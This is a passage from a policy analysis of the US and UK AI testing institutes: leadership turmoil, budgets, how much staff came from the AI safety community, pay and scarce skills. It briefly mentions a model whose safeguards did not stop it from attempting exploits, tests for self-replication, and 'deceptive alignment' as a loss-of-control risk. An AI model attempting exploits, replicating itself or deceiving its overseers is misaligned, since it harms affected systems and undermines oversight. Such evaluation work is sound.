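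Accounts of Burns's removal differ more in tone than in substance. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he was still "in the onboarding process" when Commerce chose somebody else and thanked him for his willingness to serve. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, says that the White House abruptly asked him to resign and that some officials blamed the feud with Anthropic. The Financial Express article *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted once it realised he had worked at Anthropic. None of these accounts mentions effective altruism or alignment research as a reason for the objection to him.

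His replacement, Chris Fall, had a typical background for a leader of a government science agency. He was a neuroscientist with an engineering degree who had spent more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research and directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July 2026, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). The department had not mentioned this in April, when it announced him as CAISI's next director and praised his scientific leadership. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director of CAISI.

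While Fall was in office, officials struggled over who should judge dangerous models. Anthropic's Mythos had shown that a model could carry out serious cyberattacks, and senior officials who had taken little interest in testing now wanted a say. In May the White House told CAISI to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing model assessments while the administration implemented a new executive order. The Journal reported that some of their colleagues resented this because they believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Cairncross was also at odds with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), though both had pushed to give security more weight in testing.

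The same month, Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, then lifted them two to three weeks later. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the models days before the company took them offline, and that Fall received a briefing on their abilities. It also reports that this work had little influence on the decision.

The ban on publishing had an exception. After Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 model in mid-July, NIST published a preliminary cyber evaluation of it that CAISI had carried out with AISI. In the evaluation, Kimi K3 was stronger than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, which are code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. The administration has not explained the exception, but it may have been more willing to allow reports on Chinese models than on American ones. By August,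 members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

In October, the administration planned to move three senior officials from CAISSI, as CAISI was by then called, to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to a story in The Information relayed by Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Six months earlier, according to the same report, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the institute. The White House removed Burns in about the same month. A White House official said the three officials were being moved because of coordination problems with Commerce.

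The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (November 2026) cites two former officials who said the government had asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could now alter or suppress the institute's findings. Others think the institute might gain influence and money from being closer to the president. Both could be right, but outsiders would find it hard to check the findings while the reports remain unpublished.

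### Ten million dollars a year

Congress gave the institute $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The institute also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. The loan is spread over two years, so Transformer estimates the total for 2026 at about $15 million.

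The loan also explains why published comparisons with Britain disagree. Transformer says Britain's AISI has almost six times as much money, while the Associated Press, which counts only the appropriation, puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

Money limits whom the institute can hire. Kratsios told the House science committee in July 2026 that the specialists who test models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that CAISI needed resources to attract talented people for "tours of duty". A temporary post may appeal to someone who wants to help for two years and then return to a company or laboratory, but such posts are a poor basis for a permanent team.

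Members of both parties have tried to strengthen the institute. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a Republican and a Democratic senator were preparing to reintroduce a bill to authorise its work on voluntary standards and benchmarks. In June the House science committee unanimously approved another bill, which would establish the institute in law, give it $20 million a year and order a study of moving it out of NIST. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute needs closer to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he withdrew an amendment for that sum because nobody could yet say what CAISI would need. Transformer instead attributes this to a procedural rule that capped the figure at $20 million.

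### Did its ties to the safety community make the institute fragile?

The institute's ties to the AI safety community arguably hurt it. The NIST protest, to the extent it happened, was partly about effective altruism. Lutnick removed the word "safety" from the institute's name, and the White House removed a director who had worked on alignment. An administration that distrusts the safety community might well be slow to trust an institute where one of that community's best-known members runs the tests.

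This is hard to reconcile with the fact that Christiano kept his post after the change of president, the change of name and the removal of Burns. He had founded an alignment organisation, and the press had publicised his connection with effective altruism before he started work. Unlike Christiano, Burns had just come from Anthropic, which the administration was fighting, and his job was more prominent. Burns's removal is good evidence that ties to Anthropic put an official's job at risk in April 2026, but much weaker evidence about ties to the safety community in general.

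Fall had no documented tie of either kind, yet the institute fared worse under him than before. It lost the right to publish freely, and the White House left it out of Gold Eagle, an initiative on AI and cybersecurity, although the Commerce Department took part. The officials who sidelined it wanted control over decisions about models like Mythos. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, worried instead that overzealous testing would slow companies down, whoever carried it out. Replacing the institute's alignment researchers with NIST metrologists would not have addressed either concern.

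The institute was also legally and financially weak before these quarrels. Its duties came from an executive order that the next president could revoke, no statute protected it, and its budget under Biden was only $10 million. OpenAI lobbied the administration to preserve the institute's powers, and the unanimous committee vote suggests that Congress did not see it as belonging to a movement. Britain's AISI hired more of its leaders from the safety community than the US institute did, and it has kept its role under several prime ministers. This shows that an institution can hire such people and remain stable, but the comparison is not conclusive because British governments were friendlier to the idea of AI safety.

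These other causes are enough to explain most of what happened to the institute, but not the Burns affair. That affair may have made the director's job harder to fill, because many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for one of a few companies. In July, Commerce said it expected to announce a new director within weeks, but the institute still had no permanent leader in early November.

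## What share of the technical staff came from the safety community?

Neither the British nor the American government appears to have published a count of its testing staff by background, and no outside researcher seems to have made one. Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving are easy to classify because their employers described their careers in public, but most of the people who build and run the tests are much harder to classify. The AI Security Institute comes closest to a count when it says that its 100-plus technical staff "bring experience from leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs". That could describe almost any mixture, since one former employee of Redwood Research would be enough to justify the word "nonprofit".

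Public evidence supports only very wide estimates of the share. It was probably small under the narrow definition, which counts only people who had worked at an alignment non-profit. It could be substantial under the broadest definition, which also counts anyone the safety community's talent pipeline trained or funded.

### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose an institute has N technical staff. A researcher uses public records to classify k of them and finds that a of those k people have a tie to the safety community. The true share is then between a/N, if none of the N − k unclassified people has a tie, and (a + N − k)/N, if all of them do.

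As a hypothetical example, suppose the institute has 100 technical staff, and the researcher can classify 60 of them and finds a tie for 18. The share is then between 18% and 58%. The 40-point gap equals the percentage of staff the researcher could not classify, so finding more ties among the 60 would raise both ends of the range without narrowing it.

Dividing 18 by 60 gives a share of 30%, but that figure applies to all 100 staff only if the 60 resemble the other 40. They probably don't, because MATS publicises its alumni and GCHQ does not. A random sample of just 30 of the 100 would give a better estimate, accurate to within about 15 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. Only the institute has the full staff list needed to draw that sample.

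The upper bound also assumes that people without a known tie have none. A four-sentence biography rarely mentions every course or grant, so the true upper bound is often higher than the formula gives.

The share can be estimated for six members of AISI's red team, which attacks models' safeguards. All six offered to supervise MATS fellows, and MATS's *UKAISI Red-Team* gives biographies for four of them. None of the four had worked at an alignment non-profit, so the narrow share is between 0% and 33%, depending on the backgrounds of the other two. Two of the four had worked or interned with academic alignment groups, which makes the broader share 33% to 67%. The broadest count adds Xander Davies, who founded and led a student AI safety group at Harvard, and comes to 50% to 83%. Student groups are a doubtful part of the talent pipeline, and without them the broadest range is also 33% to 67%.

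So the choice of definition can move the lower bound from zero to half within a single group of six. These six are also an unusually favourable sample. They volunteered to mentor for a safety fellowship, and their work includes alignment and control as well as misuse. A sample from the cyber or chemistry teams might look quite different. (Mentoring for MATS does not itself count as a tie here, since they do it as AISI staff.)

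The same method reveals almost nothing about AISI as a whole. Joseph Bloom and the two current research directors, Chris Summerfield and Pawan Mudigonda, bring the number of staff classified so far to seven, if all of them still work there. Four of the seven have a tie to the safety community on the broadest count. With 100 technical staff, the share is between 4% and 97%, depending on the 93 who haven't been classified. A researcher with time to check personal websites and LinkedIn profiles could narrow this range considerably.

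### Biographies, papers and job boards

Institutes choose what to include in official descriptions of their staff, often with applicants in mind. In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce named five former employers of its researchers, three of them alignment groups. The list doesn't show what share of the researchers came from such groups, because one person could account for two of the employers and DeepMind alone might have supplied several people. In 2026 a job advert for the AI Security Institute (AISI) red team described future colleagues as alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and "top universities", and mentioned no alignment non-profits. The staff may have changed by then, or AISI may only have hoped to attract different applicants. The New York Times report on AISI, which The Star in Malaysia republished, lists intelligence agencies, academia and tech companies as the sources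 of staff.

The author lists of AISI's papers are longer than its staff pages, and a press office has less influence over who appears on them. But they over-represent people whose work the institute can publish. AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so staff who work on the most sensitive tests probably appear less often. Papers can also have outside co-authors. The red team, for example, collaborates with Anthropic, OpenAI and the security company Gray Swan. Anyone who counts authors has to remove the outsiders first, or a joint paper with an alignment organisation will inflate the share.

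Job boards are weaker evidence. The opportunities board on the Effective Altruism website has listed several AISI posts, including a software engineer for the chemistry and biology team and a workplace technology engineer, alongside jobs at OpenAI and Carnegie Mellon University. These listings show that AISI's vacancies reach people interested in effective altruism, but not who got the jobs. The technology post was also on AISI's careers page, where anyone could have found it. Reading an advert on the board is neither training nor funding, so it should not make someone a safety-community recruit on any of the definitions.

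Some counts of the AI safety field include AISI itself. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists it as a safety organisation with 50 people, as many as METR (31) and Apollo Research (19) combined. This method counts everyone at AISI as part of the safety community as soon as they are hired, so the share is 100% by definition. That may be reasonable for measuring how many people work on AI safety, but it can't show where a government got its staff.

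### Alumni of MATS and similar programmes

The training programme MATS reports 631 participants since late 2021 and says that 75% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. It names AISI among more than 20 employers but doesn't say how many alumni work there. In an earlier announcement, MATS said that more than 200 alumni worked at a group of employers that included AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI and RAND, but it didn't give a number for each.

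Surveys of alumni don't show what share of the technical staff came from the safety community. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The published results have no separate category for government.

A second survey, in 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS, which analysed the results, warns that respondents were self-selected and that the sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. The survey data include government as a type of employer, but the published table has columns only for AI safety organisations and frontier companies. In one cohort of 18 respondents, the table lists 94% as working for an AI safety organisation and 100% for a frontier company. Either the categories overlap almost completely or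 somebody coded the answers wrongly, so a government column from the same table would be hard to trust.

The relevant figure is the share of AISI staff who went through MATS. Even a perfect alumni survey would give only the share of MATS alumni who work at AISI, which can be very different. If 3% of the 631 participants worked at AISI (an invented figure), that would be 19 people, or almost a fifth of a technical staff of 100. A large part of the institute could therefore come from a group too small to be listed separately in an alumni survey.

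At least some individual members of AISI's technical staff came from the safety community. MATS's *Alan Cooney* describes a 2022 fellow who went on to lead AISI's Autonomous Systems team, which assesses the capabilities and risks of frontier models. Bloom also leads a team, so MATS alumni have held posts with significant technical responsibility. But MATS chose which alumni to present, so these cases don't show how many AISI team leaders never took part in the programme. The broadest definition of the safety community also includes people who, like Cooney, had earlier careers in other fields. Before he worked in AI safety, he was an investment consultant and founded a start-up that was acquired in 2023.

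Smaller programmes make similar claims. Pivotal has 129 alumni and lists AISI first among the places where they have gone to work. LASR Labs, which runs a 13-week research programme in London, claims that 90% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety, including at AISI, according to a recruitment message by Nawab (2026). Under the broadest definition, the training alone would make a LASR alumnus part of the safety community. LASR has also received effective altruist money, as Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* records a grant of £230,010 from the funder now called Coefficient Giving. ARENA, which runs a training course in alignment, had Bloom and a colleague from AISI give participants careers talks.

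Taken together, this is good evidence that people move from the talent pipeline into AISI, and that some AISI staff help to make this possible. It does not show how many people have done so. Adding up the programmes' alumni would not help much, because some people do several programmes and would be counted more than once.

### The Citizens' analysis of October 2023

Shortly before the Bletchley summit, The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, made the best-known attempt to examine the British team's backgrounds. It concluded that the taskforce included "several adherents to the controversial 'effective altruism' philosophy". *Byline Times* published a press version, *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*.

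Neither version counts the staff. The analysis profiles four people: Christiano, Yoshua Bengio, the investor Matt Clifford and David Krueger. Only Krueger worked with the research team. The other three sat on the advisory board. The analysis omits the board's four remaining members, who were three security officials and a general practitioner. The complaints about Bengio and Clifford concern money from Google and the founders of DeepMind, not effective altruism. The "several adherents" are therefore only Krueger and Christiano, and Christiano was an outside adviser.

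*Byline Times* notes that Krueger was one of only two "expert researchers" the taskforce listed. The other was Yarin Gal, whom neither version names. This list doesn't show what share of the technical staff came from the safety community, because the taskforce already had more researchers than the two it had introduced by name.

The analysis is more useful on funding. It lists five grants to Krueger from bodies linked to effective altruism, worth about $2.3 million in total, and reports that he had been a freelance career mentor for 80,000 Hours. *Byline Times* writes that he received the money "personally", though grants to academics usually pay for students, staff and equipment. The taskforce left these documented ties out of its description of Krueger. Official biographies probably omit similar grants to other researchers, which would make any count of funding ties too low.

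Krueger's and Christiano's earlier jobs are enough to classify them both. Whether either is an "adherent" of anything is harder to establish and doesn't affect the count. The Citizens was mainly looking for conflicts of interest, which this count doesn't measure. Ian Hogarth's early investment in Anthropic was a conflict for the government to manage, and he sold his stake after joining the taskforce, but the investment doesn't make him a recruit from the safety community.

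### The 11 partner organisations

The Frontier AI Taskforce drew expertise from partner organisations as well as its own staff. By the end of October 2023 it had 11 partners, all of which it named, so each can be classified by its stated purpose.

| Partner | Type of organisation | Alignment organisation? |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals (now METR) | non-profit that tests models for catastrophic risks | yes |
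| Redwood Research | non-profit for alignment research | yes |
| Center for AI Safety | non-profit focused on large-scale AI risks | yes |
| Apollo Research | AI safety organisation that studies deceptive behaviour | yes |
| RAND | policy research non-profit | disputed |
| Trail of Bits | cybersecurity firm | no |
| Gryphon Scientific | biosecurity consultancy | no |
| Faculty | applied AI company | no |
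| Advai | company that tests the robustness of AI systems | no |
| Collective Intelligence Project | non-profit for new models of technology governance | no |
| OpenMined | non-profit for open-source AI governance software | no |

Four of the 11 partners (36%) were alignment organisations, or five (45%) if RAND is included. RAND is hard to classify because it is much older and broader than the AI safety community. Its stated purpose is general policy research, which would exclude it, but its work on AI has links to effective altruism, and MATS lists a RAND centre among the employers of its alumni. Some of the six partners marked "no" in the table might also have had funding from donors linked to effective altruism, which is not counted when classifying by purpose.

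The share of alignment organisations among the taskforce's partners had already fallen by then. The first six partners, in September, were ARC Evals, Redwood, the Center for AI Safety, RAND, Trail of Bits and the Collective Intelligence Project. Three of these were alignment organisations, not counting RAND. Of the five partners that joined over the next seven weeks, only Apollo was an alignment organisation. By February 2024 Hogarth reported more than 20 partners but named only three of the new ones. If there were exactly 20 and the original 11 were still among them, the bounds formula gives a share between 20% and 65%.

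A tally of partners gives each the same weight regardless of how much work it did, and it can hide individual careers. Heidy Khlaaf led the partnership for Trail of Bits, which is not an alignment organisation. She specialised in checking safety-critical software, and according to the taskforce she had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a code-writing model, while at OpenAI. On the broader definition, that job might well count as a tie. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined the taskforce on secondment, which blurred the line between partners and staff. OpenMined, by contrast, agreed to supply technical infrastructure for research across governments, a role closer to an ordinary contractor's.

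### Leaders, technical staff and all staff

Leaders' careers are the best documented, so readers can easily assume that the whole staff had similar backgrounds. The table compares the ranges for several groups. In it, a published biography that shows no tie to the safety community counts as evidence that the person had none.

| Group | People | Careers known | Narrow | Broader | Broadest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
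| AISI's research leaders, September 2023 to April 2024 | 6 | 6 | 0% | 33–50% | 33–50% |
| US institute's leaders, April 2024 | 7 | 7 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| AISI's research directors, late 2026 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AISI red-team members who mentor for MATS | 6 | 4 | 0–33% | 33–67% | 50–83% |
| AISI's technical staff, 2026 | 100 | 7 | 0–93% | 2–95% | 4–97% |

Irving and Krueger account for the 33% among AISI's early research leaders. Counting Jade Leung raises the share to 50%, but she worked on governance at OpenAI, and whether that counts as a company safety team is debatable. The 0% for late 2026 covers only two people, so one appointment from the safety community could raise it to 33%.

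There is no useful estimate of the share for the US institute's technical staff. If Christiano is the only person on a team of about 33 who is known to have come from the safety community, the share is somewhere between 3% and 100%.

People with ties to the safety community probably make up a smaller share of all staff than of technical staff, at least in Britain. The AI Security Institute says its policy, operations and strategy teams have experience from Downing Street, the national security community, start-ups and large companies. If 20 of 100 technical staff had a tie and none of 100 other staff did (again, invented numbers), the share would be 20% of technical staff but 10% of all staff, so the institute's critics and defenders could quote different figures and both be correct.

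AISI's growth has probably changed the share too. A handful of recruits from Redwood or the Center for AI Safety would have been a sizeable minority of its 23 technical researchers in early 2024, but only a small share once the technical staff passed 100.

The alignment non-profits were also too small to supply most of that growth. To get even a quarter of 100 technical staff from METR and Apollo, AISI would have needed to hire 25 people, half as many as the two employed in 2025. It could have recruited from other non-profits, but many of those were smaller. Their small size is the main reason to think that the narrow share is modest and has fallen since 2023. The talent pipeline, by contrast, has grown along with AISI. By 2026, MATS alone had trained more than six times as many people as AISI had technical posts, so the share on the broadest definition may have held steady or risen.

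## Were the skills so scarce that governments had to recruit from the safety community?

Governments may have recruited from the safety community because few people anywhere could test a frontier model, or because many could but few would do it on a government salary. In the first case, a government that avoided the safety community would have had to train people and wait. In the second, it could have paid more or hired a company.

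In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said of AI that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth quoted him in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first report, and the claim was hard to dispute when the department had only one frontier researcher. But a lack of experts inside government is weak evidence that they were scarce outside it.

### What the institutes asked for in job advertisements

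Job advertisements are a fair guide to what the institutes thought they needed, although employers often ask for more than they get. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* quotes two from October 2023. The taskforce wanted a senior research engineer with "excellent knowledge" of at least one of several areas, including fine-tuning, scaffolding, prompting and evaluating models. It also wanted a senior software engineer with experience of building scalable systems that protect privacy and security. Neither quoted passage mentions a background in AI safety.

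In January 2024 the AI Safety Institute listed openings for ten kinds of job. Five of them exist at any large technology company: software engineer, front-end developer, user interface engineer, head of engineering and chief information security officer. Three were for team leads on cyber misuse, safeguards and loss of control, and the other two were for research engineers and research scientists.

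The AI Safety Institute's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2024), a June advertisement for its Autonomous Systems team, lists no requirement for a safety background. This was the team most likely to need one, since it studied whether models could improve themselves, copy themselves to other computers or deceive their overseers. Engineers needed experience of writing production code, typically at least ten years, and a record of shipping complex products or publishing at leading conferences. A doctorate and experience at a leading AI company were optional.

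The formal requirements did not favour the safety community, but the selection process probably did. That August, the AI Safety Institute's application form for senior research scientists asked for up to 500 words on why they wanted to join and which technical projects the government most urgently needed "to advance AI Safety". A MATS alumnus could have answered from memory, but a good penetration tester with no interest in the debate would have had to read up on it first.

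CAISI, the American institute, accepted a wide range of skills for its Agent Security team. Applicants could have expertise in AI software, in adversarial or deep learning research, or in cybersecurity, but a degree could not substitute for experience. However, CAISI hires only US citizens, while the British institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs. The American shortage was therefore partly a result of policy.

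The Agent Security advertisement also cites a "severe shortage of candidates", but this is weak evidence that few Americans could test a frontier model. The sentence gives the legal basis for direct hiring, which lets NIST skip the ranking of applicants and the usual preference for veterans. The same sentence appears in CAISI's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* and in an advertisement for a CAISI researcher to study how AI performs in businesses and federal agencies.

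### Which skills were rare in mid-2023?

Software engineering was the easiest skill to find. The AI Security Institute's *Software Engineer*, a 2026 job advertisement, mainly requires Python, the ability to write production code quickly, and the ability to work with other people. It lists cybersecurity and experience of running AI models as desirable. The work is specialised, since it includes building the sealed environments in which models run code during tests, but a competent engineer can learn it on the job.

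Statisticians and experimental psychologists were also easy to find outside the safety community. Universities, statistical offices and drug companies employed people who could design a trial and analyse the results. The AI Security Institute's Human Influence team, which studies how AI changes people's attitudes and behaviour, uses methods from computational social science and cognitive science.

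Biologists and chemists were plentiful too, but few of them knew much about language models. In its August 2024 advertisement, AISI said it expected experts in both machine learning and a relevant field "to be rare", and encouraged people with expertise in either to apply. This was sensible, because a team with a biologist and an engineer doesn't need one person who is trained in both fields. American agencies have also recruited specialists directly. Pharma Diversity Job Board's *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model* is a federal advertisement for a biologist to lead work on chemical and biological security evaluations.

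Intelligence agencies and security firms had people who knew how to break into networks, but in 2023 most of them lacked practice in giving hacking tools to a language model and measuring what it did with them. Heidy Khlaaf of Trail of Bits was unusual in having worked on both security and language models.

Skills in agent software and elicitation were scarce everywhere, but some people outside the safety community had them. In October 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. A video game developer created AutoGPT, an early open-source agent that became very popular in the spring of 2023. The AI companies' engineers had the most practice at getting good results from frontier models, since they had built them. When the AI Safety Institute advertised for research engineers in August 2024, it accepted experience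 from industry, open-source groups or academia.

The safety community's advantage was narrower, and lay in its experience of testing models for dangerous abilities. Before the taskforce existed, ARC Evals had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test unreleased systems for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability of a system to copy itself, acquire resources and keep running without human help. By mid-2023 many programmers had built an agent to do something useful, but far fewer had built one to find the limits of a dangerous ability in an unreleased model.

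Judging the risk of loss of control was the scarcest skill outside the safety community. A recent AI Security Institute advertisement describes the work as building detailed causal models of particular scenarios, such as "deceptive alignment" in a model a company uses internally, where the model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power knew how to trace a failure to its causes, but they had no particular knowledge of how a language model might deceive people. Those who had thought about that for years mostly worked at alignment non-profits, on company safety teams or in a few academic groups.

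Governments that wanted people with years of experience working on loss of control had to recruit from the safety community partly by definition, because anyone who had done that work before 2023 would count as a member under the broader definition. The judgement of these recruits is also hard to assess, because nobody had a record of correctly predicted losses of control comparable to a penetration tester's record of networks broken into.

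### What the institutes bought from contractors

If a government can buy a skill from a company, it doesn't need to recruit for it. The British taskforce bought skills this way from its first months, and Trail of Bits's work on cyber tests is the clearest example. In February 2024 Hogarth named three more organisations that were helping "to build our evaluations suite": Pattern Labs, an AI security firm; Fuzzy Labs, a machine learning engineering company; and FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for biology research. Outsiders therefore worked on the tests themselves as well as giving advice.

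The government named Faculty, Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Pattern Labs but did not publish what each one delivered. Their specialities suggest what kind of work they did, but outsiders cannot tell whether they wrote a large part of the tests or a few reports.

Computing infrastructure is easier to buy. Hansen reports in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* that in February 2026 NIST asked which companies could run open-weight models for CAISI. It wanted them to set up newly released models quickly, handle sudden increases in use and keep none of the data. This was only a survey of the market, but NIST expected to award a contract within months.

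Contractors could not have replaced the whole team. Somebody in government has to know what work to order and be able to recognise bad work, which is especially hard with elicitation. The developer also has to trust the contractor with an unreleased model. A government that relied on contractors might still have needed five or ten expert staff in its first year, instead of 23.

The taskforce also got help from the safety community without hiring from it, through partners such as ARC Evals. A government could have hired its own team from elsewhere and still used ARC Evals for tests of autonomy. It would then have depended on the safety community as a supplier, which is a smaller commitment and easier to end.

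### Pay, and what the institutes offered instead

In the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report, Hogarth wrote that pay for machine learning researchers had "ballooned", and that companies also attracted them with prestige and the chance to learn. His answer was, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." He gave no pay figures, but later job advertisements for both institutes do, including CAISI's *Apply on USAJobs* and NIST's *AI Evaluations Scientist, Biological AI Models* (2026).

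| Date | Post | Advertised pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | UK research engineer | £85,000–£135,000 | AI Safety Institute |
| August 2024 | UK senior research scientist | £105,000–£135,000 | AI Safety Institute |
| December 2025 | US AI research scientist | $120,579–$195,200 | CAISI |
| February 2026 | US scientist for tests of biological AI | $121,785–$197,200 | NIST |
| 2026 | UK technical staff, all levels | £65,000–£145,000 | AI Security Institute |

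The two governments pay their best-paid testers almost the same, since £145,000 was worth about $195,000 in May 2026, when the New York Times reported on AISI. According to that report, republished by The Indian Express, many of the institute's workers had given up "multimillion-dollar pay packages" at AI companies. If the smallest of these was worth $2 million, AISI was paying at most a tenth as much. The report doesn't give the number of workers, and such offers go to researchers that several companies want, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary engineer gave up.

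Salary was only part of the cost for anyone who owned shares. Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic, a decision he called "expensive" when the newspaper interviewed him. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by the time of the interview it might soon be worth $900 billion.

Joining government could mean a pay rise for junior people in the safety community. The MATS stipend would come to $65,000 (about £48,000) over a full year, plus housing, while AISI's lowest technical band starts at £65,000. This helps explain why the talent pipeline was a convenient place to recruit, since many people in it had useful skills and were not yet earning company salaries.

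Governments also chose how much to pay. AISI's technical salaries are outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital jobs, and at the top level an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605. AISI had 23 technical researchers in early 2024. Paying each of them £1 million instead of £145,000 would have cost about £20 million more a year, which is less than a third of AISI's current annual budget. The government could have done this, though it would have been very hard to defend in Parliament. For a technical staff of 100, the extra cost would exceed the whole budget.

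The taskforce offered a mission instead of money, so it appealed most to people who already believed in the mission. Its October 2023 advertisement sought engineers who "care deeply about the societal impacts and long-term implications of their work". Many people would say that about themselves, but members of the safety community were unusually likely to take a large pay cut to act on those concerns. The offer therefore influenced who joined, even for jobs that an engineer from a bank could have done.

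The AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, now advertises access to several companies' models before release, ample computing power, opportunities to publish and no pressure to build products. Researchers at a company usually see only their own employer's unreleased models. These benefits might well attract an ambitious scientist with no strong views on catastrophic risk, so the institute now depends less on shared beliefs to recruit staff than the taskforce did.

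Michael Kratsios also described pay as the difficulty when he spoke to Congress in July 2026, FedScoop reported. He did not claim that too few people could test models. Some AISI staff use his phrase "tour of duty" for a period in government, and the British job advertisements of August 2024 offered contracts of 12 to 24 months.

A sense of mission can also put staff under stress. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* relays a 2026 Financial Times report that several AISI staff had gone on sick leave because of stress. The report attributed this to the intense schedule of tests on unreleased models and to fears about how fast the technology was advancing. One former employee said that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can produce a stressful and sometimes toxic culture. The sources are mostly anonymous and few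 people were involved, but the complaint is plausible, since staff who accept low pay because they think the stakes are enormous are also likely to overwork.

### Indispensable, or just willing and nearby?

The best argument that the recruits were indispensable is that very few people met all of the taskforce's requirements. In September 2023, with eight weeks until the Bletchley summit, it needed people who could get a model to show its full ability, judge the result, talk to a developer's engineers as equals, accept civil service pay and start almost immediately. Plenty of people met only two or three of these conditions. Company engineers had the skills but mostly stayed in their jobs. Security specialists were willing to work for government but had rarely used language models, and contractors needed a client with its own expertise. In such a small field, a few people can determine whether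 a project starts at all. They also attract others, which is why Hogarth named his research directors when he invited applications.

The institutes did not ask for a safety background, even for the team that studied loss of control. None of AISI's early research leaders had worked at an alignment non-profit. Most of the necessary skills were common elsewhere, and AISI bought some of them from firms. Members of the safety community were easy to hire because they already cared about the problem, had heard about the jobs from friends, and in many cases could afford to work for the salary. That doesn't show that others were unavailable. The British government never tried offering market pay, and it does not seem to have run a comparable campaign among security firms or ordinary software companies, so nobody can say how many good applicants either would have attracted.

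For most posts, recruits from the safety community are better described as willing and nearby than as indispensable. The case that they were indispensable is persuasive only for a few jobs in the first months, mainly building agents, eliciting capabilities and deciding which loss-of-control tests to run. Even for those jobs, some of the people who could do the work were on company safety teams, which count as part of the safety community only under the broader definition.

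### Has the shortage eased?

The skills are almost certainly less scarce than they were. An engineer who joins a testing team in 2026 can start with Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, instead of writing her own. Training programmes have produced hundreds of people with relevant experience, and firms such as SpecterOps sell cyber ranges for testing AI.

The British institute's advertisements have accordingly opened to less experienced applicants. Both of the taskforce posts that Computer Weekly described in October 2023 were senior, but by 2026 AISI was inviting software engineers to apply "from junior through to senior or staff". Another advertisement, copied by the job site Jobijoba, is for the teams that build agents and fine-tune models, and its pay range starts at £65,000 to £75,000. Because the institute advertises this elicitation work on its lowest technical pay band, it must expect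 either to train people or to find young people who already have the skill.

Current vacancies are harder to interpret. On 30 September 2026 all six of CAISSI's teams were "not hiring at this time". The AI Security Institute's job board had eight listings in October, at least four of which only invited expressions of interest, and its careers page later showed no open technical posts. Either institute might have had all the staff it needed, or no money for more. CAISSI may also have held off recruiting because three of its senior officials were about to leave for the White House.

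There is little sign that willingness has become less scarce. Kratsios was still describing the problem in July 2026, and the companies that compete for testers have become far richer since 2023. The work has also changed. In its *Expression of Interest*, the AI Security Institute asks for researchers with ideas for controlling AI agents more than a year from now and for investigating their misbehaviour. Very few people outside AI companies and the safety community have worked on these problems.

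## Could NIST have built frontier testing from its own measurement programmes?

When the US institute opened inside NIST in November 2023, other parts of the agency had been testing software for more than thirty years. Much of that work began before there was an AI safety community to recruit from. The work is the best evidence of what an American government team could have done with existing staff and methods.

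### Tests of search systems, doctored images and tampered models

In 1992, NIST and the Defense Department started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of tests of search systems, according to NIST's *About TREC*. NIST gave every research group the same documents and search topics, then scored all the results with the same software. The first collection held two gigabytes of text and 50 topics, according to NIST's *A Brief History of TREC*. Harman's *Overview of TREC-1* counted 25 participating groups.

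Nobody could read the whole collection for each topic, so TREC usually pooled the top-ranked documents from every system and had people judge the relevance of only those. A relevant document that no system ranked highly normally counted as irrelevant. Similarly, testers can miss a frontier model's abilities if they elicit them poorly.

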